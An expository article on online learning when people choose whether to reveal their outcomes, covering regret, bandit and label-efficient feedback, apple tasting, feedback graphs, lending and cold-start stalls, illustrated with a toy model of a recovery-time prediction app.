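# Learning from people who choose whether to reveal their outcomes: selective feedback and regret

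## The problem: a learner that sees only the outcomes people choose to reveal

Selective feedback is a problem in machine learning and statistics in which a system predicts something about each person in a long series but finds out the truth for only some of them. Often the people themselves decide whether to reveal their outcomes. Their decisions can depend on how accurate the system currently is, so the quality of its predictions affects how much data it gets, which in turn affects the quality of later predictions. The system may keep improving, or it may get stuck with an error that it cannot reduce.

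A health app might predict how many days a patient will need to recover from an operation. It learns the true recovery time only when the patient reports it, and many patients do not. *Feasibility of automated registration of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures for inguinal hernia surgery* (Meuzelaar, Smit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch clinic that made no predictions but sent 3,628 hernia patients short online questionnaires about pain, recovery and recurrence. Before surgery 77.7% answered, compared with 63.2% six to eight weeks afterwards and 43.8% at two years. Much of the non-response seems to come from effort and forgetfulness, since the share with an answer at six to eight weeks rose to 86.8% once the clinic added the answers that doctors had helped patients to give.

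### The protocol

One person, called the individual, arrives in each round of the problem. The learner is the system that issues and updates predictions.

1. The learner issues a prediction and publishes an error estimate, its current statement of how far off its predictions are.
2. The individual sees these and decides whether to opt in.
3. The outcome occurs either way, and the learner sees it only if the individual opted in.
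4. The learner incurs a loss that grows with the gap between prediction and outcome, whether or not it sees the outcome.
5. If an outcome came in, the learner updates its prediction and its error estimate. Otherwise both stay as they were.

The order of steps 2 and 3 can vary. An app might ask for permission to follow a patient before the operation, or it might send a survey months later, when the patient already knows how things went. A patient who gets the survey can decide based on the outcome itself, while a decision made before the operation can be related to the outcome only through something the patient knows and the learner does not, such as how fit the patient is.

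Apart from the gaps in feedback, this is online learning, which *Online Learning Algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi and Orabona) describes as a framework for algorithms that take in data one item at a time and build a predictive model as they go. Neighbouring problems share most of the steps but differ in what causes the gaps or in how people react. A spam filter gets user feedback only on emails that reach the inbox, an example from Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019). In *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023), an employer learns how good a worker is only after hiring them. This is a form of bandit feedback, in which the learner sees only the result of the action it took. In strategic classification, as modelled in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017), people change the features they present to get a better decision. The closest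 relative is the protocol in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026). There, the decision-maker sets a score threshold that determines whose outcomes are revealed, and a distribution map, a rule linking each deployed model to the population that results from it, describes how people react. No single paper or model has become the standard reference for the case in which individuals decide whether to reveal their outcomes and that decision responds to accuracy.

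### A small model

A very simple example makes the questions precise. It combines textbook statistics and does not come from a published paper, so the calculations apply only to the example and are separate from the published theorems.

Every individual's outcome comes from the same distribution, independently of everyone else's, with a mean θ that the learner does not know and a standard deviation σ that it does. (Knowing σ but not the mean is a common simplification. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (2023) makes it too.) The learner starts with one outcome in hand. Its prediction is always the average of the n outcomes revealed so far, and its error estimate is

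e = σ / √n

This is the standard error of an average, the typical distance between the average of n outcomes and the true mean. Suppose recovery times have a standard deviation of σ = 10 days. With 25 reports, the app's average is typically about 2 days from θ. Halving the error takes four times as many reports, so with 100 reports the average is typically about 1 day from θ.

The loss is squared loss, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, so that a miss of 10 days costs 100 and a miss of 2 days costs 4. For the next individual the expected loss splits neatly in two:

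expected loss = σ² + σ²/n = σ² + e²

The cross term vanishes because the next outcome is independent of the past average. The σ² term is the natural spread of recovery times, which no amount of data about other patients can remove, and the e² term comes from not knowing θ. With 25 reports the app's expected loss is 100 + 4 = 104, so although e is only 2 days, the typical miss for a single patient is still about 10 days. The app would mislead users if it didn't explain that its "2 days" refers to the average patient.

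### Regret

Regret measures the difference between a learner's loss and the best possible loss. If the best possible loss is 100 per patient and the learner's is 104, the regret is 4 per patient. Orabona introduces regret with a game in which an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1 in each round, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. If the numbers come from a fixed distribution with variance σ², a player who knew the mean would guess it every round. The average total loss over T rounds would be σ²T, and no strategy can do better. If the numbers follow no pattern, the natural comparison is with the best single guess chosen after seeing the whole sequence. In general, then, regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor chosen in hindsight.

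The most important property of regret is how it grows with the number of rounds, T. With linear regret, which grows in proportion to T, the learner's average excess loss never goes to zero. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than T, so the average excess loss goes to zero and the learner ends up performing about as well as the best fixed predictor.

If everyone reveals, the small model gives a concrete figure. In round t the learner holds t outcomes, so its expected excess loss is σ²/t. Adding up over T rounds,

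regret = σ² (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≈ σ² (ln T + 0.58)

With σ = 1 and a million rounds this comes to about 14, on top of an unavoidable loss of about one million. (Strictly, the best fixed number in hindsight is the average of the T outcomes, which beats θ by σ² in expectation over the whole run. That amount is the same for every T, so θ serves as the comparison from here on.)

If a learner stops seeing new outcomes after the first 25, its excess loss stays at 1/25 per round, and its regret over a million rounds is 40,000.

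Regret grows at most logarithmically even when the outcomes are not random. Orabona proves that in the guessing game, a player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T against any sequence, even if an adversary chooses each number after seeing the guess. The running average can move by only about 1/t in round t, so the guess is never far behind the best guess in hindsight. For a million rounds the bound is about 59. Random outcomes between 0 and 1 have σ of at most one half, so the small model's figure is 3.6 or less. The guarantee for arbitrary sequences is therefore larger by a constant factor but grows at the same rate. However, both results require the player to see every outcome.

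According to Orabona, John Milnor seems to have suggested the word "regret" in 1951 for an idea of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage disliked the word, partly because it might lead people to think that "the loss necessarily becomes known". Under selective feedback, the learner incurs losses that it never observes, so only someone who knows θ, or who has another source of data on the people who stayed silent, can work out the regret.

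### What the decision to opt in can depend on

In the small model, the opt-in rate p(e) is the probability that the next individual opts in when the error estimate is e. Such a rate can arise if individuals choose a best response, the option with the highest expected payoff given what the learner has published. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a firm that screens job candidates with a classifier and publishes its precision for each group, which is the share of those passing the screen who are qualified. Candidates who pass the screen must take a test that costs them c, and being hired is worth 1. A candidate's best response is to apply exactly when the published precision is at least c. A group with a precision of 65% applies if the test costs 0.6 but not if it costs 0.7. When costs differ from person to person and the learner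 cannot see them, many such yes-or-no rules add up to a smooth probability like p(e).

Publishing an accuracy figure can raise or lower use of a system. Higher accuracy attracts users. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between hypothetical programmes, each of which described its AI by the share of radiologists it outperformed. They estimated that respondents valued a ten-percentage-point increase in that share roughly as much as getting their results a week sooner. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of the sample, while another 42% were strongly against AI. The survey recorded stated choices, not whether people attended screening.

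Accurate predictions can also discourage people from opting in. If opting in means contributing an outcome to a shared estimate, and contributing takes effort, a person who already gets a good prediction has little reason to do it. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* studies this problem in a setting where several parties want to know the same mean and collecting data takes resources from each of them. If they simply pool their data, each is tempted to leave the collecting to others. Whether p(e) rises or falls as e shrinks depends on which of these motives is stronger, and the two cases lead to quite different behaviour over time.

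A published figure is an average, but an individual may react instead to how well the learner does for people like them. In *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023), the probability that a user stays depends on the model's performance on that user's own data, so a wrong prediction makes that user more likely to leave. This makes no difference when everyone shares one θ, because everyone then has the same expected error, but it matters when groups differ. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives an example close to the small model. Half the users have the value −1 and half have +1, the learner predicts the average under squared loss, and the probability that a user stays falls exponentially with their own loss. A prediction of 0 gives both groups the same loss. But if chance brings in slightly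 more users with +1, the average moves towards them, so their loss falls and more of them stay, while the other group's loss rises and more of its members leave. The imbalance grows, and the prediction drifts towards one group's value. The standard error would stay small because plenty of data keeps arriving, even as the loss for the group that is leaving climbs from 1 towards 4.

Opting in can also depend on the outcome itself. Meuzelaar and colleagues assume that patients in pain answer questionnaires more readily than those who feel fine, and they cite a Swedish register study in which responders had higher rates of chronic pain a year after surgery than non-responders. An app that learned from such reports would converge to the average recovery of those who report, not to θ, and its error estimate would keep shrinking despite this bias. Statisticians distinguish outcomes that are missing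 at random, where reporting does not depend on the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, from non-ignorable non-response, where something unrecorded affects both the outcome and whether it is reported. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) sets out the distinction formally.

Patients who stay silent don't always differ from those who reply, and when they do, the direction is hard to guess in advance. *Outcome measures after anterior cervical decompression and fusion surgery* used a Finnish register of 5,563 patients who had a neck operation, and found no difference in prescribed opioid purchases between those who answered the twelve-month survey and those who did not. The researchers could see these purchases whether or not a patient replied. Among the spine-surgery patients in *High Patient Satisfaction with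 a Digital Care Platform After Thoracolumbar Spine Surgery*, 881 of 1,729 completed a survey in the platform's app, and other illnesses were more common among those who did. In the Dutch hernia clinic, sicker patients were more likely to stay silent.

The mildest of these cases is when the decision to reveal depends only on e. In the small model, e is a function of n alone, so a decision based on e is unrelated to the individual's own outcome. The revealed outcomes remain a fair sample, the average stays unbiased, and σ/√n remains a correct error estimate. The dependence affects only how fast n grows and whether it grows at all.

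### Whose losses count

When some outcomes are missing from the record, the definition of regret leaves open whose losses to count. Suppose the app has 25 reports, σ is 10 days, and 1,000 more patients arrive. Patients who do not use the app rely on an outside option, such as a surgeon's rule of thumb that is 3 days off the true mean. The table gives the expected regret, in squared days, under three ways of counting.

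| Losses in the total | All 1,000 opt in | None of the 1,000 opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, at the app's prediction | 373 | 4,000 |
| Participants' only | 373 | 0 |
| Participants' at the app's prediction, others' at the outside option | 373 | 9,000 |

The method of counting makes no difference while everyone opts in. Once nobody does, the participants-only total is zero, so an app that has driven away all its patients looks better than one that serves them well. This is a hazard for methods that optimise on participants alone. Horowitz and colleagues count error only on the candidates who apply. Their objective is undefined if nobody applies, so they assign that case an infinite loss and add a penalty in training. They also prove that, when every group's share of qualified candidates is below the cost of the test, the classifier with the lowest error on applicants, within a broad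 class, leaves only one group applying, the one that is easiest to predict.

Counting each absent person's loss under their outside option avoids this. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies people who divide their time among several prediction services, and represents opting out as one more service, a "null learner" that never changes. It distinguishes the average error a group of people experiences across all the services it uses from the average error a service makes on its own users. The second can fall because people left, while the first rises. The outside option can also be the better choice. If the surgeon's rule were only 1 day off, the bottom right figure in the table would be 1,000, and patients would be right to ignore an app with an error of 2 days. The drawback is that this count requires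 a number for the outside option's loss, which the learner rarely has.

Using rewards instead of losses has a similar effect. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), by Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, a recommender earns one point per click, and a user who does not like a suggestion may leave for good. Regret is the shortfall in total clicks against the best policy, so when a user leaves early, it includes all the clicks that the best policy would have gone on to collect from that user. With losses, an absent user would add nothing to the recommender's total loss.

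Regret can also be measured for each individual, separately from the learner's regret. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026), which analyses a scheme for buying data from users, computes the gap between the payoff each user received and the best one available given what the others did. Under selective feedback, this would be the regret of a patient who would have done better by opting in.

From here on, regret without qualification counts everyone's losses, each at the learner's own prediction. This fits the protocol because the learner issues a prediction before each person decides whether to reveal their outcome, so there is a prediction to score for everyone. The count also needs no quantities beyond θ and σ, and it does not reward a learner for losing users. The obvious objection is that it penalizes the learner for people who may never have acted on its prediction, but a patient who never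 files a report may well have planned their return to work around the app's number.

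## When the learner's own action decides what it sees

In partial feedback problems, a learner sees only part of what happened in each round. How well it can do depends on who controls what it sees. A bank controls this itself, because it sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. If a clinic surveys one patient in ten at random, chance controls it. In the protocol above, the individual does. Most published theory covers cases where the learner or chance is in control, so it describes how fast regret grows when outcomes are rare or difficult to observe but can still be observed.

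### Full information and bandits

In much of this theory, the learner chooses an action instead of predicting a number. Each round it picks one of K actions, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and regret compares its total loss with that of the best single action. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) compares an investor with a website. The investor puts all their money into one of K stocks each day and then sees how every stock did, which is full information. The website shows each visitor one of K adverts, and its operator finds out whether the visitor clicked, but not whether they would have clicked on another. This is bandit feedback, so the operator has to divide visitors between the advert with the best record and adverts that have been shown less often.

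Researchers compare such problems by their minimax regret, the regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible sequence of losses. With K actions and T rounds, it grows like √(T ln K) under full information and like √(KT) under bandit feedback. For ten actions and a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, these are about 1,500 and 3,200, so seeing only one of the ten losses each round roughly doubles the regret.

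Both figures are far above the 14 from the small model for a million rounds with σ = 1, because small errors add more loss here. In the small model, a prediction that is off by e adds e² to the loss. When a learner chooses between two actions, each pick of the worse one adds the whole gap between their average losses. Over T rounds the learner can only just detect a gap of about 1/√T, so with a gap of that size it may pick the worse action for most of the run, adding about T × 1/√T = √T to its total loss.

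### When chance hides the outcomes

In the small model, suppose that every individual opts in with the same probability p, whatever the error estimate and whatever their own outcome. (This calculation and the lower bound after it belong to the small model, not to the published theorems.) After t rounds the learner holds about pt outcomes, so its expected excess loss is about σ²/(pt). Adding up over T rounds,

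regret ≈ (σ²/p) ln T

Each new outcome improves the prediction as much as it does with full feedback, but the learner waits 1/p rounds for it on average and incurs the current excess loss in each round. With an opt-in rate of 10%, regret is therefore ten times the full-feedback regret in the long run. The ratio is a little lower in a finite run, because the learner also ends up with fewer outcomes. A closer approximation to the regret is (σ²/p)(ln(pT) + 0.58), which gives about 121 for σ = 1, p = 0.1 and a million rounds, or 8.4 times the full-feedback figure.

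Low participation alone is thus a modest problem. If only one person in a thousand reports, regret over a million rounds is about 7,500, less than a fifth of the 40,000 for a learner that stops seeing outcomes after the first 25.

### How many outcomes a learner needs

A cleverer method could not rescue a learner whose supply of outcomes stops. To see why, suppose that outcomes follow a normal distribution and that the true mean is one of two values a distance D apart. If D is much smaller than the standard error σ/√n, the average of n outcomes looks nearly the same under both means. The best the learner can do is to guess whichever mean is nearer to the average, and this guess is wrong with probability

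Φ(−D√n / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The learner cannot tell the two means apart with any confidence until n is larger than about σ²/D². With σ = 10 days, an app that has to decide whether the average recovery takes 20 or 22 days will be right 69% of the time after 25 reports and 84% of the time after 100.

Now suppose that n never exceeds some number n\*. Take two means that are D = σ/√n\* apart and equally likely. The learner's prediction falls on the wrong side of the midpoint at least 31% of the time, and it is then at least D/2 from the truth. The expected excess loss in every round, averaged over the two means, is therefore at least

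0.31 × D²/4 ≈ 0.08 σ²/n\*

For at least one of the two means, total regret is then at least 0.08 σ²T/n\*, which is linear in T. The plain average has an excess loss of σ²/n\* per round, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With σ = 1 and n\* = 25, for every learner there is some mean that makes its regret over a million rounds at least about 3,100.

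Losses between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most one half, so a learner needs on the order of 1/D² observations to detect a difference of D between the average losses of two actions. This count explains most of the rates that follow.

### When the learner pays for labels

In label-efficient prediction, the learner sees the truth only when it asks, and it can ask only a limited number of times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds on regret, of order T√(ln K / n) for n requests. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) contains a lower bound of the same form that shrinks when the losses vary less. The counting argument gives nearly the same expression, because n observations can leave a gap of about 1/√n undetected, and a learner that misses the gap can lose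 that much in each of T rounds.

If every request also adds one unit of loss, the total is roughly n + T/√n. Over a million rounds, the total is about 33,000 with 1,000 requests, 20,000 with 10,000 requests, where the two parts are equal, and 103,000 with 100,000 requests. The best number of requests and the regret both grow like T^(2/3).

Learners can often do better than this worst case by choosing when to ask. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) reports simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, the sources of advice that the learner combines. A learner that varied its probability of asking from round to round had only slightly higher regret than one that saw every label, and it collected far fewer labels. Getting the answer before acting can also reduce regret. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), a request reveals the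 best action before the learner has to act. For ten actions (K), a million rounds (T) and 100,000 requests (n), the regret is at most about 460, compared with about 4,800 for T√(ln K / n).

Asking for feedback can also be useful in itself. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a small device, such as a smart speaker, that can answer a query itself or refer it to a more accurate model on a server. The device learns the right answer only when it refers the query. Its algorithm keeps a list of classification rules that have made no observed mistake. When the rules on the list disagree, it refers the query with a small probability p and otherwise follows one of the rules that gives an answer. A faulty rule makes about 1/p mistakes before the algorithm catches it, and the checks add at most about pT extra referrals. With p near 1/√T,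 both numbers grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no method can make both grow more slowly. This is slower growth than the T^(2/3) of label-efficient prediction because the device is compared with a rule that also refers hard cases and never makes a mistake. Some referrals are therefore good decisions in their own right, and a single observed mistake eliminates a rule.

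### Apple tasting

Some learners can find out the truth only through the decisions they make. In apple tasting, a problem Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in 1992, the learner either tastes an apple or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one each count as a mistake, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a prisoner whom a model predicts will reoffend. If the authorities keep the person in prison, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

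A wrong acceptance thus reveals itself, while a wrong rejection stays hidden. Helmbold and co-authors dealt with this by occasionally accepting something that the learner would have rejected. Take a learner that, with full feedback, makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. Under apple tasting, let it taste each apple that it would have thrown away with probability q. The extra tastings cause at most about qT mistakes. Each of the M₋ wrong rejections now happens about 1/q times before a tasting exposes it. The total is at most

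M₊ + M₋/q + qT

and the best choice of q, √(M₋/T), turns this into M₊ + 2√(T M₋), which is their published bound. With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 4, the learner tastes 2% of the apples it would have rejected and makes about 400 mistakes on top of M₊.

Whether it matters that the learner can't see the outcomes of what it rejects depends on the kind of rule it is looking for. Suppose there are infinitely many varieties of apple and exactly one is good. With full feedback, a learner can reject everything until the good variety turns up, and it makes one mistake. Under apple tasting, the number of mistakes grows like √T, because the learner has to keep tasting unfamiliar varieties or risk repeatedly throwing the good one away. If exactly one variety is bad, the learner can accept everything until it tastes that variety, so it makes one mistake even under apple tasting. Raman and colleagues prove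 that when some rule in the learner's class fits perfectly, the best learner's number of mistakes is either bounded, of order √T or of order T. With full feedback, only the bounded and linear cases exist. When no rule fits perfectly, they show that the best learner's regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T), where L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with full feedback. This settled a question that Helmbold and co-authors had left open.

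In all these results, the learner does not choose the order in which the apples arrive. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose it. Their example is a company that picks which applicants to interview, and in what order, to find out which features of an application matter. If some rule fits all n points perfectly, there are exactly four possibilities for the best learner's mistakes: they stay bounded, grow without bound but at most like log n, grow roughly like √n, or grow in proportion to n. If no rule fits perfectly, regret grows roughly like √n or in proportion to n.

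Choosing the order can greatly reduce the learner's mistakes. Suppose that each applicant has a score and that everyone above an unknown cutoff is suitable. If an adversary chooses the order and can always produce a score between any two others, it can force mistakes in a constant fraction of rounds. A company that chooses the order can interview applicants from the highest score down and stop after the first unsuitable one, so it makes at most one mistake. But choosing the order doesn't help much when the learner is looking for a single good variety of apple. With √n varieties and √n apples of each, the learner either tastes most of the varieties or risks throwing away all √n good apples.

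Devale and colleagues' algorithm for the √n case repeats two steps. It drops every rule that would accept only a few of the remaining points, because if such a rule were true, rejecting everything would wrongly reject only those few. Then it accepts the point that the largest share of the remaining rules would accept. If that is a mistake, all the rules that would have accepted the point are eliminated, so the algorithm cannot make many such mistakes. Once no rules remain, it rejects all the remaining points.

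### Feedback graphs

Alon and colleagues put all these cases into one framework, drawing each action as a point and adding an arrow from action i to action j if playing i reveals the loss of j. Under full information, every action has arrows to all actions, including itself. Under bandit feedback, each action has an arrow only to itself. In apple tasting, one of the two actions has arrows to both, and the other has none.

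An action is observable if at least one arrow leads to it. It is strongly observable if it has an arrow to itself or if every other action has an arrow to it. Alon and colleagues prove that the graph alone determines how fast the minimax regret grows with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The table leaves out constants and the dependence on the number of actions, except in the last row, which uses the paper's lower bound of T/4.

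| Graph | Example | Growth of regret | One million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action strongly observable | Full information, bandits, apple tasting | √T | 1,000 |
| Every action observable, but not all strongly | One costly action that reveals everything, several others that reveal nothing | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Some action unobservable | An option whose result no action reveals | T | at least 250,000 |

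If no arrow leads to an action, that action's loss could be 0 in every round or 1 in every round. The learner cannot find out which, so it will do badly in one of the two cases.

Regret grows as √T in some problems and T^(2/3) in others because the regret from each observation differs. Suppose two actions have average losses that differ by D. Detecting the difference takes about 1/D² observations. In apple tasting, if throwing the apple away is the better action, tasting it adds only D to the average loss, so detecting the difference adds about D × 1/D² = 1/D to the regret. Failing to detect it adds up to DT. The worst case for the learner is when these are equal, at D = 1/√T, which gives a regret of √T. If the only informative action has the maximum loss of 1, as in the table's second row, detecting the difference adds about 1/D² instead. The worst case is then D = T^(−1/3), which gives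 a regret of T^(2/3). With a million rounds, this D is 0.01, and the learner's regret is about 10,000 whether it takes the informative action 10,000 times or loses an extra 0.01 in every round.

A learner that sees every loss except its own has regret of the same order as one with full information. Alon and colleagues give the example of a police officer who stands in one of K places each day. Criminals leave unnoticed if they see the officer, and an evening report lists the crimes in all the other places, so the officer never learns whether their presence prevented anything.

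These results assume that the learner knows the graph, at least after each round. The algorithm uses the graph to compute the probability of seeing each loss, then divides each loss it sees by that probability. This corrects, on average, for the losses it doesn't see. Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2016), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs*, study the case where the graph stays hidden. In their example, an online seller posts a price. A buyer who accepts a price would also have accepted any lower one, so the seller learns about other prices from a sale. But to know what each other price would have revealed, the seller would need to know the most the buyer would have paid.

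Hiding the graph can make even a problem with two actions unlearnable. In Cohen and colleagues' construction, one action always has a loss of 1/2. The other has a loss of 0 or 1, averaging either 3/8 or 5/8. In both cases, whichever action the learner plays, it sees the second action's loss as 0 in 3/8 of rounds and as 1 in 3/8 of rounds, and sees nothing in the remaining quarter. The hidden losses are all 0 if the average is 3/8 and all 1 if it is 5/8. The learner cannot tell the cases apart, so its regret is at least T/16 in one of them, even though every graph in the sequence is strongly observable.

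This is an extreme form of selection on the outcome, since whether a loss is missing depends on its value. If the graphs are independent of the losses, Cohen and colleagues recover the √T rate even though the learner never sees the graphs.

### Lending to people whose repayment the bank has never seen

Lending has the structure of apple tasting, but with applicants' features and noisy outcomes. The bank rejects anyone whose predicted repayment falls below a cutoff, retrains on the applicants it accepted and repeats. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, call such a bank a greedy learner and prove that it can settle permanently on a wrong rule.

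In their example, a tenth of applicants belong to a group whose features do not overlap with anyone else's. The group's true average is slightly above the cutoff. If the bank starts with 25 outcomes from the group, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true average is 0.2 above the cutoff, the initial estimate has about a 16% chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the bank rejects the whole group. Data from other applicants cannot correct the estimate, because they share no features with the group, so the bank loses 0.2 on every member who applies from then on. Its expected loss therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds.

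Overestimating an applicant's chance of repaying is less dangerous than underestimating it. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* that when a bank wrongly accepts people, it sees the defaults and can correct its model.

The simplest remedy is to accept everyone for roughly the first T^(2/3) rounds, then fit a rule and never change it. Jiang and colleagues show that the total loss then grows like T^(2/3). Their own method keeps learning and adds a bonus to each prediction that is larger for applicants who differ from those already in the data. It accepts an applicant if the prediction plus the bonus exceeds the cutoff, so the bank accepts some uncertain applicants whom the prediction alone would reject. The bonus shrinks as outcomes come in. The total loss grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. To reduce the average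 loss per round to ε, this method needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds, while the simple remedy needs about 1/ε³.

In practice, the gain over a greedy learner varies a lot. Jiang and colleagues replayed ten public datasets as streams, with two cutoffs for each. With linear regression, their method had the lowest total loss of seven methods in 18 of the 20 cases. On a bank marketing dataset with the lower cutoff, its loss was 75, compared with 164 for the greedy learner. With logistic regression on the same dataset, the two losses were practically equal, at 23.2 each. Jiang and colleagues also cite Sculley, who found that a greedy spam filter did better than Helmbold and co-authors' random tasting. Real data often contain enough overlap between groups for a greedy learner to correct its mistakes, so the failure in the theorem can happen but is not the usual result.

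A suitable bonus is harder to calculate for a neural network. Pacchiano and colleagues instead add the new applicant to the training data with the made-up label "repaid", retrain the network, and accept the applicant if the retrained network predicts repayment. Among applicants whom the current model would reject, this procedure was three to five times as likely to accept those who deserved a loan as those who did not. Both papers assume that the bank's decisions do not change who applies or how applicants present themselves. *Strategic Apple Tasting* allows decisions to change how applicants present themselves, and work on performative prediction allows them to change who applies.

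An outcome can also be partly hidden. Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, study a provider that predicts AI services' demand for computing power and reserves capacity accordingly. If demand exceeds capacity, the provider sees only that it ran out. A learner that averages the demands it saw in full leaves out the largest ones, so its estimate is too low. It then reserves less and sees even fewer of the large demands. Chen and colleagues prove that this downward drift occurs even if the learner mixes in a fixed share of complete historical data. As a simple illustration, suppose demand is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the provider reserves its estimate of the average. If half the weight is on historical data, capacity settles at 1/3 instead of the true average of 1/2, and with no historical data it shrinks towards zero.

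Their method estimates how far demand exceeded capacity in each shortage and raises the penalty when shortages occur in a row. They tested it by replaying records from Alibaba's cloud, with demand scaled between 0 and 1 and shortages counted twice as heavily as surpluses in the total loss. On a record of memory use by an image-generation service, its average error was 0.0104 and its total loss was 2.4. A method that adjusted a safety margin from past errors had an error of 0.0637 and a loss of 33.1. The new method's error rose to 0.0445 without its estimate of uncertainty and to 0.0161 without its estimates for shortages. On a related dataset, though, using a different forecasting model lowered the loss from 5.4 to 4.3.

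### When the individual can refuse

Every remedy described so far relies on an action that always produces an observation. A label-efficient learner can request a label, a bank can approve a few doubtful applicants, and a provider can reserve more capacity. The action may add to the learner's loss, and the regret bounds come from weighing that loss against the value of the information.

The health app has no such action. It can change its prediction and its published error estimate, but neither forces a patient to report. A bonus for uncertainty would identify the patients whose reports would be most useful, but it wouldn't get them to report. Paying patients might persuade some of them, but they could still decline. A missing report is also less informative than a shortage, which at least shows that demand was above a known level.

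In a feedback graph, a refusal removes every arrow for that round. If people refuse at a fixed rate, regardless of the outcome, the only effect is the factor of 1/p from the small model. The theory of changing graphs helps little beyond that case. Cohen and colleagues, for example, assume that the environment fixes all the graphs before the first round, but with an opt-in rate p(e), each round's graph depends on how accurate the learner has become. A learner with a large error estimate may get no new outcomes at all. Then n stays below some n\*, and the learner's regret is linear by the counting bound.

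## When people opt in only if the learner is already accurate

If people share their outcomes only with a learner that is already accurate, the learner has a cold-start problem, because it needs those outcomes to become accurate. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) describes this problem for AI assistants, which work better with personal context such as health data. Users may want evidence that an assistant is useful and trustworthy before they share any. They may also give access only after repeated successes and withdraw it after a single serious failure.

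Some evidence suggests that satisfied users stay. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) studied users of the Meta AI assistant. When the rate of heart reactions on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. If the chance of staying were otherwise 50%, that would make it about 52%. This is only a correlation, and users can be satisfied for reasons other than accuracy.

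### The stall

In the small model, give each individual a tolerance, the largest error estimate at which they will still opt in. Suppose that σ = 1 and that tolerances range evenly from 0 to 0.5. The opt-in rate is then the share of people whose tolerance is at least e:

p(e) = 1 − 2e for e below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

(These calculations again belong to the small model, not to published theorems.) The table shows how long the learner waits for its next outcome.

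| Outcomes so far (n) | Error estimate (e) | Opt-in rate | Average wait, in arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0 | never ends |
| 5 | 0.447 | 10.6% | 9.5 |
| 9 | 0.333 | 33.3% | 3.0 |
| 25 | 0.200 | 60.0% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 80.0% | 1.25 |

A learner that starts with four outcomes never gets more, because nobody opts in. Its excess loss stays at 0.25 per round, so its regret over a million rounds is 250,000. By the counting argument, any other way of computing the prediction from four outcomes would also give linear regret.

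A learner that starts with five outcomes waits about 9.5 arrivals for the sixth, and each new outcome shortens the next wait. It reaches 100 outcomes after about 159 arrivals, compared with 95 if everyone opted in. Its regret over a million rounds is about 18, only about 5.5 more than if everyone opted in. Starting with five outcomes instead of four therefore reduces regret by almost 250,000.

The general condition for avoiding a stall is that somebody's tolerance is above the current error estimate. If c_max is the largest tolerance in the population, the learner needs

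n > σ² / c_max²

With σ = 10 days, a health app whose most tolerant patients accept an error estimate of up to 2 days needs more than 25 reports, or more than 100 if they accept only 1 day. This threshold depends only on the most tolerant people. Everyone else's tolerance affects how fast the learner improves after passing it.

When nobody opts in, the learner in the small model can't tell whether it is one outcome short of the threshold or a thousand. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) models a similar situation, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Each client has its own threshold for joining, and the gain from joining depends on how many clients took part in the last round. According to the paper, the operator of a real system cannot observe these thresholds directly.

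Learning stalls permanently only if there is a level of error above which nobody opts in. If the opt-in rate were e^(−10e), it would never reach zero, but a learner that started with one outcome would wait about 22,000 arrivals for its second, about 1,200 for its third and about 320 for its fourth. Its regret would eventually grow only logarithmically, but for the first few thousand people the learner would probably look stalled.

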